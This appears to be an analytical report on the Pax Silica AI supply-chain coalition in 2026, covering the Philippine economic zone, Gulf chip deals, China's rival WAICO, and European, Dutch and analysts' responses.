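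Left-wing critics share some of this worry, fearing that the Philippines will supply minerals, land and cheap labour while foreign companies keep the most valuable work. The peasant movement KMP called the zone a "massive sellout" and said it could displace farmers and fishing communities. Aeta Indigenous communities also live around New Clark City. *Philippines' Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral 'plunder'* (Beltran, 2026) quotes critics who accused the authorities of dealing insincerely with the people affected.

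*Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), by the environmental group Center for Environmental Concerns, calls for an assessment of the cumulative effects across the country. Its reasons are that chip factories need ultrapure water and produce contaminated wastewater, and that supplying the zone could require more mines, power plants and transmission lines elsewhere. The demand is reasonable because an environmental permit for the zone alone would not cover most of that damage.

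Trade Undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo replied that the foreign companies will have to cover the social costs of their development, without extra government subsidies. That could work for pollution if regulators measure it and charge for it, but it is a weaker answer for farmers who do not want to leave their land. BCDA also said it will bar heavy industry from the zone, which might reduce pollution but is hard to reconcile with plans to process minerals there.

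Opposition grew before Trump's visit to Manila in November 2026. Police used force against protesters, and Kapatid, a group that supports political prisoners, said the number of such prisoners had risen from 551 to 857 in one day. On 18 November, members of the left-wing alliance Bayan tried to march to the presidential palace.

Trump left without an agreement on the zone. *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026) reports that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had said beforehand that it was not on the agenda, and that trade officials still hoped to sign a framework by the end of the year. So far the project consists mainly of reserved land, a rent waiver and a marker that Helberg helped unveil in May.

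### Chips for the Gulf

The UAE and Qatar want advanced American AI chips in return for their energy, building sites and capital. Companies have needed a licence to export these chips to the Gulf since 2023. The main chip agreements were separate bilateral or commercial deals, made before either country joined Pax Silica.

| Date | Agreement | Chips or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | US-UAE data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts planned; up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year under reported preliminary terms |
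| May 2025 | Nvidia's deal with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company | 18,000 chips at first, several hundred thousand over five years |
| September 2025 | US licences for Microsoft in the UAE | Computing power equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips |
| November 2025 | US authorization for G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
| November 2025 | US authorization for Humain | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |

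The Abu Dhabi campus would eventually use as much power as the whole Philippine zone. In return for access to chips, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home, and to tighten its rules against passing American technology to others. Under the preliminary terms, G42 would get a fifth of the chips and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. G42 is building the first large site, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle. Its developers planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

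The licences announced in 2025 covered far fewer chips than the original agreement. G42's authorization covered about a third of its reported annual share and came with security and reporting requirements. Authorized chips have not necessarily arrived. Microsoft gave the clearest evidence of deliveries in November 2025, when it said it had brought computing power equal to 21,500 A100s into the UAE under licences from the Biden administration.

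Qatar has made its biggest AI commitment as an investor. In December 2025 its state-backed AI company, Qai, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield announced a $20 billion venture to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. The 2025 agreements did not give Qatar a public chip quota like the UAE's.

Saudi Arabia has not signed the Declaration, but the Saudi company Humain received the same authorization as G42 on the same day, so countries do not have to join Pax Silica to get American chips. Bahrain, also outside the coalition, signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

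The UAE probably sees membership as a way to protect and extend an arrangement it already had. It took G42, G42's cloud subsidiary Core42 and the AI investor MGX to the June summit, where its minister of state promised to support the coalition through investments and shared projects, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

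The war with Iran has made Gulf data centres a riskier investment. It halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026. In March Helberg described cables, ports and other infrastructure as becoming "the battlefield", The National reported. He said the war made American cooperation with the UAE on AI more meaningful. The war is also a reason not to put too much of the coalition's compute in one region.

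#### Could the chips help China?

American critics of the Gulf deals worry that someone could smuggle the chips to China. A Chinese company could also rent computing time in a Gulf data centre, perhaps through a front company, without any chip leaving the building. G42 has faced particular suspicion because it used to work with Huawei and other Chinese firms. It agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

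In February 2026 G42 proposed a tracking system intended for Pax Silica countries. The system would continuously record the location, control and authorized use of advanced American chips in G42's data centres, with cryptographic records to make tampering easier to detect. This would clearly improve on periodic audits, which can miss what happens between inspections. G42 says other coalition members could copy the system, which incorporates American cybersecurity standards.

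Tracking could quickly expose a missing chip, but it would be less effective against a customer who lies about who they are, because the chip would be in the right building, running work that G42 had approved. So G42 would also need to check who owns and controls its customers. Because G42 has a commercial interest in passing these checks, American officials or independent auditors would need direct access to the records.

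## How China, allies and analysts have responded

### China's criticism and its rival organization

Chinese officials have mostly attacked Pax Silica as a closed club. On 16 November 2026, a day after ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive "small circles". The remarks appear in 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a Chinese financial site, but they match what the state press soon wrote. Science and Technology Daily accused the ten governments of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and leave those countries' own companies with fewer customers.

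The point about costs is fair, since minerals refined outside China will probably be more expensive for years. The word "blockading" is much harder to defend, because the San Francisco Declaration does not itself stop any sale, while China has restricted exports of several minerals that chipmakers need.

China also offers its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia, and reports that ten of the founders are African countries.

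*A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that WAICO was a response to Pax Silica. Li proposed WAICO more than four months before the first Pax Silica summit, so Pax Silica cannot have prompted the idea, but competition with Washington may have hastened the launch.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration, no secretariat | Intergovernmental organization with headquarters in Shanghai |
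| Entry | Washington looks for partners with useful strengths | Open to any willing government, as first proposed |
| Size | 26 signatories, counting Italy | 38 members in September 2026 |
| Main offers | Investment, joint projects, help with buying American AI | Training, application centres, a shared weather system |

When China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese foreign ministry official said it would have an open-door policy, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That policy suits governments with no chip factory, major port or mineral deposits to offer Pax Silica. President Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather system for 30 countries, according to IANS's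 *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026).

China's most valuable offer is probably its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Just before the July conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would make little progress without models like this. However, a model that large needs a lot of expensive hardware, which many WAICO members lack. Beijing is also considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models, which could stop companies from releasing new ones but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

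Some Western specialists doubt that WAICO is significant. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarize a private discussion at which speakers called it more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. The speakers also said it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members seems wrong, since African countries make up about a third of the founders.

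### Pressure to pick a side

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Singapore's membership of WAICO is less certain. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups, and so did Alekeyev's (2026) November opinion piece, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*.

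On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners that signing the Declaration was a commitment they could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the report, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft did not name China. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents", and the Chinese embassy in Washington said that politicizing technology would only hold back AI.

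The letter would add a condition that is not in the Declaration. The State Department also addressed the draft to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, some of which never joined Pax Silica.

Even the draft's wording is open to interpretation. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) points out that much depends on what Kazakhstan has promised WAICO and whether those promises affect specific Pax Silica projects. Sending civil servants to a training course in Shanghai is unlikely to endanger a mineral contract with an American company, but adopting Chinese technical standards for a port or data centre might.

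The State Department had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to Alekeyev. Kazakhstan has not commented publicly and continues to work with both sides. WAICO grew from 29 members to 38 by September, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The State Department's plans also do not fit a strict rule, since Indonesia, a founder of WAICO, is a candidate for the second phase of the department's cargo-checking project.

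Kazakhstan is also hard to threaten. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American nuclear power plants, The Times of Central Asia reports. It borders China, which is one of its main trading partners. The Kazakh political scientist Zamir Karazhanov, quoted in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026), thinks the country is unlikely to stop working with China on AI. Kazakhstan developed its national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI, and its teachers use OpenAI's products.

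Other countries may try the same approach. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) argues that South-East Asian governments can still work with both powers, but need to organize themselves better first.

### Europe's digital sovereignty

European critics worry more about depending on Washington than about choosing between Washington and Beijing. Before the EU signed, the Spanish think tank Elcano argued that Pax Silica divides countries into allies, which help build the supply chain and would get priority in a crisis, and clients, which can buy chips and models but on American terms. In Elcano's view, even the allies would work under political and financial rules that Washington sets.

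Elcano also thought the United States preferred to deal with European countries one at a time, because a divided Europe has less bargaining power. It partly blamed Europe for this. The EU's 2023 Chips Act aimed to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, but governments mostly pursued their own national projects.

The worry became more concrete in the summer of 2026, when the US government held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized in August, participants said many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about their access to the most advanced American models. Even a European bank that keeps its data in Frankfurt may have no good alternative if Washington blocks the next version of the model it uses.

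Helberg responds that American technology can help countries achieve sovereignty. In late February he said that AI exports should support other countries' "sovereign AI" ambitions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. A country could own its data centres and control its data while buying chips and models from American companies. It would then have considerable control over daily operations, but not over future supplies of those chips and models.

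The US government has also been slow to offer foreign companies a larger role. In February Michael Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative to integrate partner countries' companies with American AI technology. The Atlantic Council found no mention of it in the guidance the Commerce Department issued the following month, and foreign companies appeared unable to join the groups proposing export packages.

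The European Commission called its signature a contribution to sovereignty, but it signed mostly for practical reasons. It expected better coordination with allies, more secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European companies.

The Commission has the better argument for now. Signing does not stop the EU from subsidizing European chip factories or buying from European cloud companies, and the United States accepted the EU as a bloc, which Elcano had not expected. Elcano's warning would become much more serious if Washington made access to chips or models conditional on ending other partnerships, as the draft letter suggests it might.

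### The Dutch dispute over ASML

The Netherlands has more to lose than most members if Pax Silica turns into a system of shared export controls. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never allowed their sale to China. Chipmakers can still produce fairly advanced chips with the better versions of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing each wafer several times, although this is slower and wastes more chips.

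Under American pressure, the Dutch government began to require export licences for the more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in 2023. American officials and members of Congress have since pushed for limits on older machines and on servicing machines already in Chinese factories, which need regular maintenance and spare parts. The Dutch government wants to make its own licensing decisions, and China has been one of ASML's largest markets.

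Washington can apply pressure without Pax Silica. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and ASML's machines contain important American parts.

The Dutch case is a rough test of whether membership adds to this pressure. The Netherlands resisted American invitations for months, then joined in June with the dispute over ASML still open. If Washington used membership to extract tighter controls, it might have insisted on a deal first. The main Dutch restrictions on ASML also predate the coalition. So far, American law and direct talks seem to matter much more than membership.

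According to Reuters, Pax Silica is meant to encourage export controls, among other things, and the San Francisco Declaration defines sensitive technology broadly enough to cover even ASML's older machines. If the Dutch sign the declaration and then restrict servicing in China, the case that membership brings pressure will be much stronger.

### What analysts doubt

Analysts in the United States, Spain and Australia mostly accept that AI supply chains are too concentrated, but they are more divided on whether this coalition can do much to change that.

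#### Non-binding texts and broad aims

Elcano considers the Declaration mainly a political signal, because it created no new chip policies. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), notes that Australia already belongs to more than 30 agreements on minerals, technology and economic security. In ASPI's view, Australia lacks projects with reliable customers and investors, not declarations to sign.

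Bean, of ORF America, replies that a loose declaration lets the United States tailor a separate agreement to each partner's strengths. This is a good answer if those agreements contain real obligations. A company deciding whether to build a gallium refinery needs a contract with a buyer, which a binding declaration would not provide.

The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, even sees the vagueness as an opportunity, because countries that move early can help decide who does what. It wants Australia to offer data centres as well as minerals, noting that investors announced more than $100 billion for Australian data-centre capacity between 2023 and 2025.

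Pax Silica's breadth is a separate problem, according to ASPI, because every extra part of the supply chain brings in more governments, agencies and regulators that can block a decision. ASPI warns that the coalition could become "a forum that discusses everything and delivers little". It recommends that members agree on who refines, who manufactures and who guarantees demand, and that Australia concentrate on a few projects.

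The Atlantic Council sees advantages in covering the whole supply chain in one coalition. Earlier American schemes treated each part of the chain separately, so a country could be a preferred partner in one and second-class in another. India, Singapore and the UAE objected when the Biden administration put them in the second tier for access to advanced chips. The coalition's broad scope probably helps Washington recruit members but makes it harder to get them to complete any of the work.

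#### Missing neighbours and American tariffs

The absence of Canada and Mexico is hard to defend on the grounds that Washington chooses members for their capabilities, because both countries would qualify. Elcano lists Canada as a source of raw materials and Mexico as a centre for packaging and testing chips. A better defence is that the United States can work with its neighbours through other agreements, which makes their absence less damaging than it first appears.

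The Atlantic Council was more worried about minerals. It wrote in the spring that Australia and India could not meet the coalition's needs alone. Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan joined in June, which partly addressed this concern.

American tariffs create a more serious conflict. In 2025 the Trump administration put tariffs of 15% on most goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea, and the rates have changed since. A Japanese company that invests in an allied refinery has to consider whether Washington will later put tariffs on the refinery's output. The AI Action Plan adds to this concern by proposing tariffs to discipline allies.

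Bean's best answer is that American officials, despite their "America First" politics, have accepted that the United States cannot secure these supply chains alone. Governments have also kept joining despite the tariffs. But signing requires almost nothing of a government, while a refinery has to make money for decades. The Atlantic Council argues that partners need to see benefits lasting beyond the next three years, roughly the rest of Trump's term. Exempting the coalition's projects from tariffs would be a useful start.

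#### The wait for new mines and refineries

Elcano expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least a decade, because new plants need specialist chemicals, equipment and experienced staff as well as funding. ASPI also cites slow permits, high energy costs and the risk that subsidized competitors will drive down prices.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a ten-year wait is a reason to start now. Elcano suggests that the coalition reduce the danger in the meantime with shared mineral reserves and insurance against disrupted supplies. ASPI wants long-term purchase agreements and possibly price floors, so that a new refinery can survive a price war.

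The Atlantic Council proposes a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the ore, which would give those countries a stronger reason to choose the coalition over China. It also wants skilled workers to move more easily between members, because new chip factories need engineers to run them. As a more immediate test, Bean wanted to see specific investments, mineral purchase agreements, construction starting or money from Congress by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026.

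### Fast deployment and shared safety rules

The analysts also disagree about what Pax Silica means for AI governance. The Atlantic Council calls it an "innovation-first coalition" that still needs common standards, and suggests turning it into something close to a shared regulatory zone. Its concern is partly commercial, because different rules in each country make AI products harder to sell. Shared standards could also cover how companies test their models for dangerous abilities, which the coalition's texts do not address.

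Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in their discussion feared Pax Silica and WAICO would together split the debate over AI governance into two camps. These participants also doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. That cooperation is unlikely to begin in Pax Silica, which was built to reduce dependence on China.

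Alekeyev sees a safety element in the Washington Model, a set of voluntary rules that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. He treats it as part of Pax Silica, although the coalition's governments did not sign it.

Supporters think of safety mainly as control over who has the technology. Bean argues that without a coalition like this, some countries will be left behind or choose less secure AI, and that Pax Silica can help prevent China and Russia from dominating the field. He also thinks tracking shipments could make chip export controls easier to enforce.

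This argument has some force because a few countries hold most of the computing power. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If governments knew where the chips were and who used them, they could also enforce safety rules on the largest training projects. Pax Silica's members have not agreed to do so, and keeping chips away from a hostile government does not make a model trained in Texas or Abu Dhabi safer.

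WAICO's founders promised to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but it is unclear how they will. One contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* thinks the organization could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models. Another, the economist Alicia García Herrero, believes China's main aim is to dominate the next phase of AI.

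Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to put safety first when recruiting governments. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's AI meeting in July, governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity as the top priority, while most other groups chose safety.
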